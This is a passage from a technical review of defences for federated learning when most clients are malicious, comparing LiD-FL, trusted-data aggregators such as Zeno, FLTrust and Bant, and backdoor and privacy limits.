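Two variants of LiD-FL use updates from all the clients in each round. Both assume the server knows the number of honest clients, which is 14 in these tests. The nearest-neighbour variant picks an update at random, groups it with the 13 updates closest to it, averages them, and sets the group aside. It repeats this until no updates remain, which produces groups of 14, 14 and 7. It then applies the average of one group chosen at random. The enclosing-ball variant forms each group by using a quick approximation to find the 14 updates that fit inside the smallest ball.

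If one group contains all the honest updates, the server has about a 33% chance of picking it. That is slightly lower than the 40% chance of drawing a single honest client, but averaging 14 independent updates divides the variance of their noise by 14.

The results with 60% malicious clients on FEMNIST are mostly better than for plain LiD-FL.

| Method | Logistic regression: worst | Network: worst | Network: Little | Network: label flipping |
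|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LiD-FL | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Enclosing-ball | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With the network, the nearest-neighbour variant scores 0.77 under five of the six attacks, almost as much as the norm-bounded mean does under random noise. It recovers most of what plain LiD-FL loses by using one client at a time, but it requires every client to train in every round.

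The enclosing-ball variant is less reliable. Its 0.63 under the Little attack has a standard deviation of 0.29, which again fits one collapsed run in five. It also falls short of 0.77 under the omniscient and Empire attacks. In all three attacks, every malicious client sends the same vector, so 14 copies form the smallest possible ball and the server always collects them first. Seven copies are left over, and the server may average them with honest updates. This could explain the weaker results, but Liu and colleagues do not settle the question.

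### Missing comparisons

None of the baselines can handle a malicious majority, even in theory, so their failure with 60% and 80% malicious clients was predictable. Liu and colleagues discuss two earlier defences that can, FLTrust and the method of Zhao and Wan, but do not test them because both require trusted data on the server. Newer candidates for comparison include the covariance-based method of Liu, Huang and colleagues and *FedGuard* (2025), which is designed for a large malicious share, several kinds of attack at once and clients with very different data. The LiD-FL experiments test only the first condition, a large malicious share. *FedGuard* also cites an estimate that more than 90% of registered accounts may be compromised on some mobile operating systems. At that level, LiD-FL would need ten models, and a test with 35 clients would include only three honest ones.

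The experiments also omit a more basic baseline, which is a client that trains alone. Other clients cannot poison its model, so any federated defence has to beat its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each client has about 950 training images, or 95 per class. If a network trained on those alone reached 0.45, LiD-FL's 0.50 would be a small gain for thousands of rounds of downloading and voting, but the case for LiD-FL would be much stronger if it reached only 0.30. The experiments show that LiD-FL keeps a usable model through most of the attacks, but without this baseline they don't show that honest clients gain from taking part.

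All the LiD-FL results come from Liu and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a direct follow-up. Their code is public, so others could rerun the 80% network tests to correct the repeated rows, and do a few dozen runs under the Little attack to see how often training collapses.

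## How is the right model picked, and does trusted data make the list unnecessary?

When training ends, a LiD-FL server has L models and no data for choosing between them. A small set of examples known to be genuine would let it choose. But the server could also use those examples during training to judge the clients' updates, and then it might not need a list.

Charikar and colleagues defined this setting alongside their list-decodable methods and called it semi-verified learning. The learner has a large dataset, of which only a fraction α is genuine, and k trusted points from the true distribution. They were thinking of crowdsourced data and unreliable sensors, where someone can carefully check a few entries but not all.

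### Turning a list into an answer, and back

A method for list-decodable learning can be turned into a method for learning with a few trusted points, and vice versa. With L candidates on a list, a learner should need on the order of log L trusted points to pick a good one. Conversely, a learner with no trusted points can use a method that needs k of them to build a list. It draws k points at random from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were trusted, adds the result to the list, and repeats. All k points are genuine with probability about αᵏ, so after on the order of (1/α)ᵏ draws the list probably contains a good answer. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, each draw has a 0.008 chance of being entirely genuine, and 373 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that is.

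Converting in both directions can make the list much longer. If we ignore constants, picking from a list of 1/α answers takes log(1/α) trusted points, and converting back gives (1/α)^log(1/α) answers. For α = 0.01, a list of 100 answers grows to more than a billion. Only a method that works with a single trusted point converts back to a list of about 1/α.

### How many examples the choice takes

Suppose the server has n trusted examples that played no part in training. It measures each model's error rate on them and picks the lowest. If all L measured rates are within ε/2 of the true ones, the chosen model's true error rate is within ε of the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, one measured rate is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/2), and the chance that any of the L is off is at most L times as large. To keep that chance below δ, the server needs

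n = 2·ln(2L/δ)/ε².

Coming within 0.1 of the best of five models with 95% confidence therefore takes about 1,060 examples, and with 50 models it takes about 1,520. The number of parameters in the models doesn't affect how many examples are needed. Tightening the margin to 0.01 adds far more examples than lengthening the list does, bringing the total for five models to about 106,000.

Poisoned models are often much easier to tell apart from good ones. If one model has an accuracy of 0.55 and the other 0.02, the server only has to come within 0.5 of the best, and 36 examples are enough. (An honest client can make the same choice for itself with its own held-out samples.)

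The server could avoid keeping a list by using trusted examples to pick a model in every round, but this would take far more data than picking once at the end. As with the clients' votes, reusing the same examples would make later models depend on them, so each choice would need fresh ones. At about 2,300 examples per choice, 1,500 choices between two models would take about 3.5 million. Even then, each choice could raise the error rate by up to 0.1. If the clients' votes maintain a list instead, the server needs trusted examples only once, to pick the final model.

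### A few trusted points in many dimensions

A list reduces the need for trusted data most when the server estimates a mean. The average of k trusted points is typically about σ√(d/k) from the true mean, so without a list, the number of trusted points needed grows with the number of dimensions d. Picking from a list avoids this growth, but the result can be no more accurate than the best entry. With lists of about 1/α entries, the error therefore stays at order √log(1/α) even for Gaussian data, however many trusted points the server uses to choose.

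*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* removes this limit for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. Its longer lists contain an entry within any desired error ε. With a list of L candidates, about (log L)/ε² trusted points are enough to pick an entry with that accuracy with 99% probability. The server can compare two candidates by projecting the trusted points onto the line between them. The average of k projections has a standard deviation of 1/√k, so k must be of order 1/ε², and the factor log L accounts for the number of candidates.

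Ignoring constants, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 give a list of about 2,200 entries and require 31 trusted points. For the image classifier with 1,310,922 parameters, averaging trusted points alone would require more than five million of them. A model of that size would still need far too much untrusted data to be practical. According to the same paper, the best possible error rates for semi-verified learning are an open question.

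In some problems, a fixed number of trusted points is enough however large the problem is. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider customers who each rate r randomly chosen products as good or bad. A fraction α of the customers rate truthfully, and the rest may coordinate their lies. If α is greater than 1/2ʳ, a constant number of trusted ratings is enough to recover nearly all the true ratings. With ten ratings per customer, one truthful customer in a thousand is enough. For example, if the untrusted ratings show only that all products have the same quality, one trusted rating determines whether they are all good or all bad.

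The untrusted data must come from on the order of Nʳ customers, where N is the number of products and r is the number of ratings per customer. For 100 products and ten ratings each, that is 10²⁰ customers. The constant is also large, because the number of trusted ratings the fast algorithm needs grows as 4ʳ, or about a million for r = 10.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to expose liars among people who label data. In the simplest case, a fifth of the workers always label correctly and the rest may lie. If more than 80% of workers agree on a label, it must be correct, because there are too few liars to form that majority. Otherwise, the learner asks a trusted expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. This removes at least a fifth of the workers, so the honest share rises from 1/5 to at least 1/4. If the learner adjusts the threshold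 each time, further checks raise it to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so four questions are enough. The method also allows honest workers to make mistakes, but only at a rate below α/16, where α is the honest share. For α = 0.2, that limit is 1.25%.

A federated server can't dismiss clients this way, because honest updates all differ and no single one is correct.

### Using trusted data only where the clients disagree

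Zhao and Wan argue that going through a list wastes trusted data. Their aggregator filters the updates much as SIFT does, but where SIFT would search the few remaining high-variance directions for candidates, it uses the server's trusted data, which gives one answer immediately. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining updates, and find the p directions of greatest variance.
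2. If the variance exceeds a threshold in all p directions, score each update by its squared distance from the mean within them, after rescaling them to equal variance. Remove each update with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, use the average trusted gradient in those p directions and the average of the remaining updates in all the others.

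If μ_A is the trusted average, μ_S is the average of the remaining updates and P is the projection onto the p directions, the estimate is

μ̂ = Pμ_A + (I − P)μ_S.

In the earlier example with groups of updates near −100, 0 and 100, the multi-filter returned a candidate for each group. Here the server checks which group its trusted gradient is near, since that gradient is typically within about σ of the right group.

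The method works because trusted data give an accurate estimate of the gradient in a few directions, even when the estimate is inaccurate overall. For Zhao and Wan's digit classifier, which has 25,450 parameters, the average of 50 trusted gradients can be about 23σ from the true gradient, where σ is the standard deviation for one example. The theory requires the number of directions, p, to be greater than 8/α, so α = 0.3 needs at least 27. Within 27 directions, the same average is off by only about 0.7σ.

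With enough clients, a single trusted point gives an error of order σ/√α, while picking from a list takes on the order of log(1/α) trusted points. Because the method needs only one trusted point, a server without trusted data could still use it to produce a short list. It would treat a few random updates as the trusted point, one after another, and get about 1/α candidates.

The server doesn't need to know α precisely either. With k trusted points, p can be anywhere between order 1/α and order k/α, so with 50 trusted points the server can guess well below the true α.

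### Error rates and lower bounds

For strongly convex losses and at least on the order of d/α clients, Zhao and Wan bound the final distance from the best model. If each client has n examples and we leave out logarithms, the error is of the following order:

- **Additive contamination:** (σ/√α)·(1/√k + 1/√n)
- **Strong contamination:** (σ/√α)·(1/√k + 1/√(αn))

The term with k comes from the trusted data and the term with n from the clients. Under additive contamination, with 50 trusted examples and 1,000 per client, the first term is more than four times the second, so giving clients more data would hardly improve the bound.

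Under strong contamination, the clients' term is larger by a factor of 1/√α. An attacker who keeps only the most extreme fifth of the honest updates can make their average squared distance from the true gradient five times as large in some direction. The filter has to tolerate this extra spread, so fake updates can also be farther from the true gradient without being removed. The trusted term doesn't change, because the attacker can't replace trusted examples.

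Zhao and Wan also prove lower bounds for estimating a mean. When there are few trusted points, no method can reliably achieve an error below σ/√(2α) under additive contamination or σ/(√2·α) under strong contamination. For α = 0.2, these limits are about 1.6σ and 3.5σ. The algorithm's error is within a constant factor of these limits.

However, the lower bounds hold only if k is at most

ln(d/4)/(2α(ln(2/α) + 1)).

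For the digit classifier with α = 0.3, this is five trusted points. The limits don't cover a server with 50, which might do better. For Gaussian data, the selection result from 2025 shows that more trusted points can reduce the error further.

### Why the attacker must not see the trusted data

Suppose half of the clients are honest and, in one direction, the true gradient is 0 but the trusted average is 0.3. An attacker who knows this can send copies of the honest updates reflected around 0.3. The server then receives one cluster around 0 and its mirror image around 0.6, with the trusted average halfway between them. It can't tell which cluster is honest, so it can do no better than the trusted average of 0.3, which it already had without the clients.

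Zhao and Wan therefore assume that the attacker never sees the trusted data. Their algorithm also uses this data only in its last step, after filtering has fixed the p directions, so that the errors in the trusted average are independent of those directions.

The trusted examples are harder to keep secret over many rounds. The server broadcasts each new model, and a Byzantine attacker knows the algorithm and all the updates. The attacker can estimate how much of the latest change to the model came from the clients and subtract it, which leaves roughly the trusted gradient in the p directions. If the server reuses the same examples, the attacker learns more about them every round. Drawing new trusted examples each round would prevent this but require many more of them.

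### The tests with 500 clients

Zhao and Wan ran simulations with 500 clients and a total of 50 trusted examples. In the first, on linear regression, each client had 100 examples and 350 of the clients were malicious. With 25 coefficients to learn, their method did about as well as Zeno and a filter that keeps the updates closest to the trusted gradient. With 100 or more coefficients, only their method converged reasonably well. This fits the theory, since 50 examples can't determine 100 coefficients and the other two methods rely on trusted data in every direction. With 150 malicious clients, all three methods worked, and theirs still worked best.

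The malicious clients sent only random noise, centred on zero with variance 0.2 in each coordinate. A plain average of all 500 updates would be about 30% of the honest gradient, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 per coordinate. Plain averaging might therefore have converged too, only more slowly, but Zhao and Wan didn't test it. The malicious updates also had no common direction, so the experiment hardly tested the step that uses trusted data. Identical malicious updates far from the true gradient would have been a harder test.

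On the digit classifier, the distance filter failed to follow the true gradient for the first ten iterations. Zeno did much better than the filter but worse than the new method. The theorem's guarantee is weak in this case because, with so few clients and 120 examples each, it bounds the error of one gradient estimate at about 48σ, roughly twice the error of the trusted average alone.

### Earlier defences with server data

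Most other defences of this kind check each client separately against the server's data. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains on a small clean dataset and compares each client's update with its own. The client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The server then rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

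The combined step can never point away from the server's own update, whatever share of clients is malicious. But attackers can still push it sideways, because an update at 45 degrees to the server's gets a trust score of 0.71. When Cao and colleagues tested attacks optimised against FLTrust, with fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of clients malicious, a digit classifier had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues object in *Bant* (AAAI 2026) that FLTrust's theory assumes all clients sample the same data distribution, which is unrealistic for federated learning.

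Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, test what each update would do to the loss. The score of update u at model w is

f̂(w) − f̂(w − γu) − ρ|u|²,

where f̂ is the average loss on a few trusted examples, γ is the step size and ρ sets a penalty for long updates. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. As long as b is at least the number of malicious clients, every update it keeps scores at least as well as some honest one. One honest client is enough in principle, but the server needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. It draws its trusted examples only after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to them.

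Xie and colleagues published a convergence proof that covers neural networks and concluded that one trusted example per round would be enough in theory. Molodtsov and colleagues found an error in the proof. The proof treats the loss on the trusted examples as an unbiased estimate of the new model's true loss, but the server chose that model because it did well on those examples. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, which used 20 clients and four trusted images per round, Zeno still converged better than the median and Krum when most clients were faulty.

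### Newer defences with server data

*FedGuard* uses the fact that models are usually more confident about examples they have trained on. The server gives every client a few clean "seed" images to include in its training. Before federated training starts, the server trains 100 models of its own on these images, some honestly and some using known attacks. It fits a classifier that separates honest models from malicious ones by their confidence on the seed images, compared with a reference model. During training, it excludes every client the classifier labels malicious. The paper gives no convergence proof.

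The seed images aren't secret in this design because malicious clients also receive them, so an attacker could train properly on them and do harm elsewhere. The tests mix seven attacks in the same round, which is harder to defend against than the usual single attack, but none of them adapts to the detector.

One of FedGuard's results is hard to explain. In a test with 30 clients, only three of them honest, it reached 93% accuracy on handwritten digits that were split very unevenly between clients. The paper describes a split that sends most images of each digit to a single client. The three honest clients should therefore have had, between them, more than a handful of images for only two or three of the digits, and the roughly seven seed images can't include all ten digits. A model trained on these images alone should do much worse. Perhaps the split was less extreme than the paper describes.

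In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) have the server compute each client model's loss on trusted data. A clustering algorithm splits the losses into a low and a high group, and the server averages the models in the low group. The method needs at least one honest client, and the server doesn't have to know how many are malicious.

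The published argument for convergence is only a sketch. If every model's trusted loss is within η of its true loss, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss, then that model's true loss is at most 2η above the average true loss of the honest clients' models. The algorithm actually averages a whole group of models, which the sketch doesn't cover.

One malicious model with an extremely high loss can also stop the clustering from excluding the other malicious models. The clustering starts with one group centred on the lowest loss and the other on the highest. Suppose the honest models have losses near 0.5, four malicious ones have losses of 3, and a fifth has a loss of one million. The fifth then forms the high group by itself, and the server averages the other four malicious models with the honest ones. In the tests, all the attackers used the same method and did not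 cooperate in this way.

In Bant, the server gives each client a weight that depends on how much its gradient would reduce the loss on a trusted sample. It mixes these weights with those from the previous round, so an honest client doesn't lose all its influence after one unlucky gradient. The server ignores any gradient that would raise the trusted loss in that round. A variant, AutoBant, searches for the weights that give the lowest trusted loss after the step.

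Molodtsov and colleagues prove that both methods converge if at least one client is honest in each round, and their result for AutoBant covers non-convex losses. Two errors remain no matter how long training lasts. One depends on how much the honest clients' data differ, and the other shrinks as the trusted sample grows, roughly in proportion to its size.

The table shows each paper's results at the largest malicious share it reports for these tasks, under the most damaging attack at that share. The last row gives the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity for detecting an irregular heartbeat. For FLTrust and FedGuard, the last column shows the accuracy of plain averaging.

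| Defence | Task | Trusted data | Malicious share | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, Cao and colleagues | Digits | Fewer than 100 images | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| *FedGuard* | Digits, even split | About 7 images | 90% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Loss clustering, Kritharakis and colleagues | Digits | 4,000 images | 50% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Bant, Molodtsov and colleagues | Heart recordings | 100 recordings | 80% | 0.946 | 0.953 |

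These scores look better than LiD-FL's, but classifying handwritten digits is easier than the tasks in the LiD-FL tests. The amount of trusted data also varies widely. Kritharakis and colleagues gave their server 4,000 trusted images, compared with 6,000 images for each client, so the server could probably have trained a good digit classifier alone. They also started the attacks in round 15 of 50, when the model had already learned much of the task.

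The Bant test used five hospitals, so with 80% of them malicious, only one was honest. The test shows that the defence can protect one hospital's contribution, but not that hospitals gain by working together. Another measure, the F1 score, fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 under attack. False alarms lower this score more when few patients have the condition.

Defences also tend to do worse in their competitors' tests. On the heart recordings, FLTrust scored 0.952 when 60% of clients flipped labels but only 0.061 when 80% sent reversed and scaled-down copies of the honest average. Zeno scored at most 0.163 under any of the four attacks. In FedGuard's tests with evenly split digits, FLTrust reached 26%, but it had about seven trusted images and was designed for closer to 100.

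### When the trusted sample is missing or biased

The case for keeping a list, as LiD-FL does, is that suitable trusted data may not exist. Federated learning is most useful when the data are private, as with medical records or typed messages, and then the server may have no right to collect even a sample. To handle clients with different kinds of data, several earlier methods require the server to hold a representative sample from all of them. Molodtsov and colleagues, who use server data themselves, call this requirement unrealistic and say it undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

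A biased sample can mislead any of these defences. If the server's digits include no 7s, a model that reads every 7 as a 1 scores as well on them as an honest one, although it gets about a tenth of all digits wrong. LiD-FL's clients have 7s and can vote against it. Bias can also make honest clients look malicious. If a server's medical records come only from adults, an update from a children's hospital may raise the loss on them, and Zeno or Bant would discard it. In Zhao and Wan's method, the estimate includes any bias the trusted gradient has along the p directions, and adding clients doesn't reduce it.

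The amount of bias that is acceptable in the trusted data depends on the task. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the trusted data don't differ too much from the clients' data overall. Bant still worked in the hospital test, even though its 100 trusted recordings came from a public database and not from any of the five hospitals. A public dataset may therefore be good enough for a common task such as reading heart recordings, but a suitable one is less likely to exist for something like predicting what people type in a new app.

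A biased sample can also lead the server to choose a worse model from the list. If the bias shifts each model's estimated error rate by up to b, the chosen model's error rate may be 2b higher than the best model's, plus the sampling error ε. But the bias affects only this one choice, made after training, whereas in the other defences it affects every step and can keep pulling the model in the same wrong direction. A server that has kept the list can also choose again when better data arrive, or send all the models to the clients so that each can pick the one that best suits its own data.

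## What does the guarantee leave unprotected in a real deployment?

A list can satisfy the LiD-FL theorem even if its models work well for only some of the honest clients, or if an attacker can control every model in it with a secret signal. The theorem bounds an average loss, and it assumes that all honest clients have similar data.

### Honest clients with different data

Suppose 60 of 100 clients are malicious, and the 40 honest ones form two groups of 20 with different data. The server keeps two models, the minimum for α = 0.4. They are a useful model G, with a loss of 0.50 for both groups, and a poisoned model P. The server draws a malicious client, whose update produces a model N with a loss of 0.49 for the first group and 4 for the second. The first group votes for N and the second for G. The attackers give N and P 30 votes each, so the server drops G, which has only 20. On their next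 turn, the attackers submit a model with a loss of 4 for the first group and 3.9 for the second. The honest votes split again, and the attackers divide theirs between the new model and P, so the server drops N. Neither group now has a model with a loss below 3.9.

If the groups had similar data, all 40 honest clients would have voted for G or for something about as good. When their data differ, the server has to choose L large enough to protect each group's favourite. A group's favourite is safe if the group has more than 1/(L + 1) of the votes, so two groups of 20% each need L = 5. The relevant α is therefore the share of the smallest group the server wants to serve, as in Das and colleagues' work on batch regression.

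Serving small groups makes training much slower. A group's model is certain to improve only when the server draws both that model and a client from that group. With two groups of 20% each, this happens in one round in 25, compared with one in five for 40 similar clients. If the honest clients formed ten groups of 4% each, the server would need 25 models, and each group would get only two or three such rounds out of 1,500. Liu and colleagues leave the case of clients with different data to future work, so nobody has proved that training converges there.

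Clients may also differ by degrees, without forming clear groups. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals so that their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. A server would have to decide how much two hospitals must differ before each needs its own model.

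### Clustering without an honest majority

Most methods that train one model per group of clients need an honest majority in every group. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement with a method meant to keep honest and malicious updates out of the same average.

Their system compares every pair of updates by direction and length, then runs DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The system averages each cluster separately and returns the result only to that cluster's members. It never has to identify the honest cluster, because malicious clients in a cluster of their own can poison only the model they get back. In effect, the system keeps a list of models and assigns each client to an entry.

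In tests on image classifiers, accuracy under attack averaged about 0.8% below that of ordinary training without attackers. Targeted attacks, including backdoors, succeeded at most 5% of the time, even when Wang and colleagues designed one against their own system.

The method depends on malicious updates looking different from honest ones. If 60 attackers joined a cluster of 40 honest clients and each shifted its update in the same direction by one standard deviation of the honest noise, they would move the cluster's average by 0.6 standard deviations in every round. DBSCAN also groups distant points together if a chain of close neighbours links them, and an attacker who controls most of the clients has many it could use to build such a chain.

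### A model with a hidden trigger

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs with a particular feature, called a trigger. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) give the example of attackers who label cars with certain stripes as birds. The trained model then mistakes cars with those stripes for birds but recognises other cars correctly.

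Suppose one validation image in 10,000 shows a striped car, and misclassifying it gives a loss of 10. The backdoor then adds only 0.001 to the average loss. If the malicious client's training otherwise lowers the average loss by 0.01, honest clients will vote for the model. The theorem still holds, because the list contains a model with a low average loss, but that model has a backdoor. The attackers can try to put backdoors in all the other entries too.

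A trigger that never occurs in honest data is even harder to detect. Suppose the corner pixel is black (value 0) in every honest image given to the 62-class classifier. An attacker can set the weight between that pixel and the class "8" to 10 without changing any prediction on honest images. Anyone who later turns the pixel white (value 1) multiplies the odds of an "8" by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Strong convexity doesn't prevent this backdoor. If the loss includes a penalty of c|w|²/2 with c = 0.001, the backdoor's weight raises the loss by 0.05. Honest clients that estimate losses to within 0.05 may not notice the increase. Further honest training removes the backdoor very slowly, because only the penalty affects this weight on honest images. With β = 1, each gradient step shrinks the weight by a thousandth, so 300 good rounds would leave 74% of it.

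According to *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), attackers want a backdoor to reach as many honest clients as possible without making the model worse on legitimate inputs. A vote on validation loss favors such a model. Measuring only average loss on trusted data has the same weakness, since a few hundred clean images are unlikely to include the trigger.

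### A guarantee for each prediction

Cao, Jia and Gong offer a guarantee for individual predictions in place of one for the average loss. Their server draws many random groups of k clients, trains a separate model with each group, and labels an image by a majority vote of the models. If f of the m clients are malicious, the share of groups with no malicious member is

s = (m − f choose k) / (m choose k).

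At worst, the attackers control every model trained with at least one malicious client and make all of them switch from the leading label to the runner-up. This reduces the lead by at most 2(1 − s). If the lead without an attack is larger than this, no attack during training can change the label. The proof makes no assumption about the image, so it also covers images with a trigger.

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, s is about 0.82, so the top label must lead by more than 37 percentage points. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models this way on handwritten digits. For 88% of the test images, the label was correct and 20 malicious clients could not have changed it.

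The guarantee doesn't hold when most clients are malicious. A lead can't exceed 100 points, so more than half of the groups must be free of malicious clients. With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, at most 66 can be malicious. Even if every client trains alone (k = 1), more than half must be honest. Cao and colleagues also proved that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

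A list could help here too. Suppose 40% of the clients are honest, every client trains its own model alone, and the honest clients' models all give an image the same label. That label gets at least 40% of the votes. At most two labels can get that many, so the server could return every label that does. But the clients would lose the benefit of training together, and their models, each trained on little data, would often disagree.

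### Misjudging the honest share

Ordinary robust aggregators also need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Suppose there are two attackers, but the server uses a trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end. If the honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 and the attackers both send 1,000, one false value remains and the result is about 251. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending larger values. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that underestimating the number of malicious clients can lead to arbitrarily large errors.

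Overestimating the number of attackers adds only limited error. If the server prepares for f̂ attackers among m clients and only f are present, the best possible worst-case squared error is of order f̂/(m − f − f̂) times the honest variance. With 100 clients and no attackers, preparing for 45 makes this ratio 0.82, while a plain average would have no error. This analysis assumes an honest majority and attacks that aim only to make the model worse.

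LiD-FL has a similar asymmetry. The table shows what the theorem guarantees when the true α is 0.4 but the server chooses the minimum list size for a different α.

| α the server assumes | L | Expected good rounds in 1,500, at least | Bound on remaining error, relative to L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.4 | 2 | 300 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 5 |
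| 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

A cautious server should therefore assume a low α, but it also has to limit how many accounts can join, because every fake account lowers α further. If the server knows that at least 40 of its m accounts are real clients, it can keep m/40 models, rounded down. That is two models for 100 accounts and 100 models for 4,000 accounts, and with 100 models only one round in 10,000 is sure to be useful. The attacker may not be able to remove the good model, but can stop it from improving. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions limiting how many new clients can join in each round as one countermeasure.

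### The cost of a vote

After the first round, LiD-FL clients can keep the old models and download only the new one, but the server still has to send a whole model to every client to gain one client's update. The image classifier is 5.2 MB, and the corrected voting condition requires 687 clients at α = 0.4, so each round takes 3.6 GB of downloads. Only one round in five is guaranteed to be good, so each guaranteed step of progress takes about 18 GB. With the same 3.6 GB, federated averaging could collect updates from all 687 clients.

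The work per round doesn't have to grow with the number of enrolled clients, because the server could have a random sample of them vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 voters would be enough under the same assumptions, even with a billion phones enrolled. The sample has to be larger than 687 because the share of honest voters in it now varies by chance. Each voter also needs a copy of every model on the list, which takes more work if the voters change every round.

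The nearest-neighbour variant makes better use of each vote by averaging updates from many clients. But it requires the server to compare individual updates, which many federated systems try to keep secret.

### What the server and the other clients can see

Updates can reveal private data. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructs training images pixel by pixel from a client's gradients. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent this by letting the server see only the sum of all updates. For example, if two clients want to send 3 and 5, they can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The server learns that the sum is 8 but neither original number.

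This also prevents the server from checking individual updates, so it can't run Krum, a multi-filter or FLTrust in the usual way. The conflict doesn't arise on every platform. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that only four support secure aggregation.

LiD-FL uses one update per round, so secure aggregation can't hide it among others. More parties can also recover the update than in ordinary federated learning, because every client receives the old models and the new one, w + u, where u is the update. A client can subtract each old model from the new one to get at most L candidates for u, one of which is the exact update. When most clients are malicious, most of those who can do this are malicious. They don't necessarily learn whose update it is, and an update that combines 20 local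 steps may reveal less than a single gradient. A client could add random noise to its update for protection, but this would increase V, the gradient noise in the convergence theorem.

The votes are easier to protect because the server needs only the totals. However, a malicious client could hide 500 votes in one masked message, so each client would have to prove that it had voted only once. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) provides a general method for checking hidden messages. Each client splits its update into shares, which are points on a random curve, and gives one to every other client. The others use their shares to check a proof that the update passes a public test, and the server combines the results. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a digit classifier trained with EIFFeL was as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

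EIFFeL uses Reed–Solomon codes to correct false shares. Each share of an update is a point on a curve, and it must take at least f + 1 points to determine the curve, or f attackers could pool their shares and read the update. Correcting f false shares out of m then requires 2f < m − f, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious. With more attackers, several curves may fit the shares, which is the same ambiguity that led to list decoding.

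MUDGUARD hides clients' updates even when most clients are malicious, but it needs at least three servers, with fewer than half malicious. In a test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, one round took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. If a clustering error puts a single honest client in a cluster of attackers, they can still recover that client's update by subtracting their own from the cluster's total.

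### How likely is a malicious majority?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that research on poisoning greatly exaggerates the number of attackers. Google's keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of clients, or take over the training software on up to 0.01%.

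Their argument is mainly about cost. A cheap phone costs about $25, so the phones alone would cost $2.5 million to make up 0.01% of Gboard's clients and $25 billion to outnumber the real ones. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. The developer of a popular app might reach a large share of clients, but would probably also control the server, in which case no defence on the server would help. Hospitals and banks are unlikely attackers because they have contracts with one another and professional staff to maintain their software.

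Even a small number of attackers can do harm if the server uses a plain average. On FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients sent malicious updates. With simple robust rules, attacks by 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues found no defence against poisoning in seven of nine industrial platforms, so many deployed systems may lack even these rules.

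Chen and colleagues also found that many attacks become weaker and less reliable under realistic conditions. For instance, some attacks need at least four malicious clients in every round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, the attacker must control about 71 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked in a given round. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also notes that data poisoning takes a lot of resources in large systems, because its success depends on the number of malicious clients.

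These arguments concern attackers who take over real clients. With open enrolment, an attacker could control 71% of accounts by adding 245 fake ones to 100 honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already prevent this. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

Experiments by Tertulino and colleagues support both sides of this argument. They added fake hospitals to ten honest ones and measured how well the model ranked patients by their risk of dying, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. When ten fakes trained on real records with reversed labels, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all scored below 0.2. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues that gives less weight to clients with similar updates, resisted this attack but failed against only five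 fakes that added random noise to make their updates look different. Every defence that relied on the updates' content failed against at least one attack once half of the participants were fake.

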